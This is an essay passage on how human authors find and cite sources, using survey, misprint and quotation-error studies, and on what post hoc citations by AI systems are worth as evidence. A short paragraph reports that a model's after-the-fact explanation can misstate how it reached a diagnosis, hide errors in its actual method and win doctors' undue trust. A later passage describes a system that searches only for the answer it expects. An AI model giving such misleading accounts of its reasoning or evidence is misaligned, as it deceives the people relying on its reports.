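Human authors don't always read a work, draw a claim from it and then cite it. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references in their own papers (*How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, 2022). Respondents rated how much each reference had influenced their research choices, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2, meaning at most a minor influence, such as adding a sentence or two to the discussion.

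A reference that had little influence on the project may still be the source of a sentence in the paper, so the 54% is not a rate of post-rationalization. The timing of the references is more relevant. An earlier version of the study, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), reports that authors found 58.2% of their references before the project or in its early stages, and the rest during the analysis, while writing, or during peer review. Authors knew references less well if they found them while writing rather than before the project, and were more likely to have found them through a database search. By the time they were writing, they had already made most of their research choices and were often looking for something to support a particular point, much as a post hoc citation system does.

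Only about 15% of the 63,049 authors invited completed the survey. The 54% may be too high for citations in general, because the researchers deliberately sampled obscure papers as well as famous ones, and famous papers receive most citations and are more likely to have had a major influence. All the figures also depend on authors' own accounts of what influenced them, which Nisbett and Wilson would have treated with suspicion. These accounts are probably more reliable than the shoppers', since a paper that somebody has read is a much more obvious influence than the position of stockings.

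Misprints provide evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, examined about 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper from 1973 and found 196 with errors such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 different errors, and one of them appeared 78 times. Authors rarely make the same slip by chance, so most of them must have copied the reference from another paper's list. If the first person to make each error had consulted the original and everyone who repeated it had copied, the share of authors who consulted the original is

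45 distinct misprints / 196 misprints in total ≈ 23%

Some of those who introduced a new error had probably been copying too, so Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints spread. In their model, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, then either consults the original or copies what is there, and may add an error either way. This lowered the estimate to about 20%. They extended the work to 12 papers in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* and concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations.

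That doesn't mean that 70–90% of authors hadn't read the paper, because someone can read a paper and still copy its details from a convenient list. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rule this out. The database they used had also introduced 16 of the 88 errors they checked. Their method works only for very famous papers, because others don't collect enough misprints. Still, authors who copy references are a good human parallel to GPT-4.1, which can reproduce a much-cited reference whether or not it learned anything from the work.

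Researchers have also checked whether cited works support the claims attached to them. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 such claims in medical publications. They estimate that 16.9% misrepresented the source in some way and that 8.0% did so seriously. In one serious case, an author stated that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited works that didn't mention the syndrome. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

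Two earlier reviews estimated different rates of quotation error. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the rate at 25.4%, while Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, put it at 14.5% and classed about two thirds of the errors as major. Much of the gap comes from the reviews using different denominators. Authors often cite the same work for several claims, so dividing the errors by works gives a higher rate than dividing them by claims. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 estimate by claims, it fell to 17.0%. The error rate showed no trend from the 1980s onwards, so medical authors had not become more careful.

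These rates of incorrect citation set a modest standard for AI systems to meet. They can't be compared directly with Saxena and colleagues' figures, which count whole outputs rather than single claims. They also don't measure how often human citations are faithful, because an author can find a paper in a last-minute search and still describe it accurately.

### Does it matter how a source was found?

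If people add so many citations after writing the claim, one could argue that a citation was never meant to record how the author found it. Since Hans Reichenbach, who wrote about the distinction in 1938, philosophers of science have separated how someone arrives at an idea from how they justify it. A mathematician may guess a theorem and prove it a year later, and the delay doesn't weaken the proof. By the same reasoning, a page that establishes the score of a football match justifies a sentence about the score, even if the system wrote the sentence first.

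Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this view. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation doesn't describe how the model reached the diagnosis, but it helps a doctor verify it. They warn that such an explanation could also hide errors in the model's actual method and lead doctors to trust the model too much.

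The argument from justification is sound when the reader examines the evidence itself, as with a proof. Most readers of a cited answer see only that some page agrees, and what this is worth depends on how the system searched. Suppose that 80% of pages on a subject agree with a claim when it is true and 30% agree when it is false, and that a reader starts out thinking the claim as likely true as false. If the system picks one page without regard to the claim, and the page agrees, the reader should raise the probability to 73%:

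0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now suppose the system searches ten pages and shows one that agrees. It will almost always find one if the claim is true, but it will also find one 97% of the time if the claim is false, because the chance that all ten disagree is only 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. The reader sees the same marker but should now raise the probability only to 51%, because the system doesn't show the disagreeing pages that would have revealed a false claim.

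The order of the steps doesn't cause this. If the same system reported that eight of the ten pages agreed and two did not, the probability would rise above 99%, even though it had written the claim first. Gemini's old double-check button partly did this, since it also flagged disagreement. A system that searches before it writes can be just as one-sided if it searches for the answer it expects, as GPT-5.4 nano did when it put remembered brands into its queries. The calculation also treats the pages as independent, but many web pages copy from one another, so a long list of sources can go back to a single mistake, as the 78 identical misprints show.

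Readers may also count the same evidence twice. Someone who sees a confident answer with a source may think that the model knew the answer and that the page independently confirms it. If the model took the answer from the page, the two are one piece of evidence. The same may be true if the answer came from memory, because the model may have learned it in training from the same page or a copy. The reader has two pieces of evidence only if the model's memory and the page come from different origins, and readers can't tell from the citation marker whether they do.

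Citations also do more than justify claims. Baethge and Jergas list three purposes: to support a claim, to direct readers to earlier work, and to credit other scholars. A well-chosen post hoc citation can do the first two, but it may credit the wrong people, because the model may have learned the claim from somebody else. Human citations have the same weakness, which is why Teplitskiy and colleagues object to treating citation counts as a simple measure of influence.
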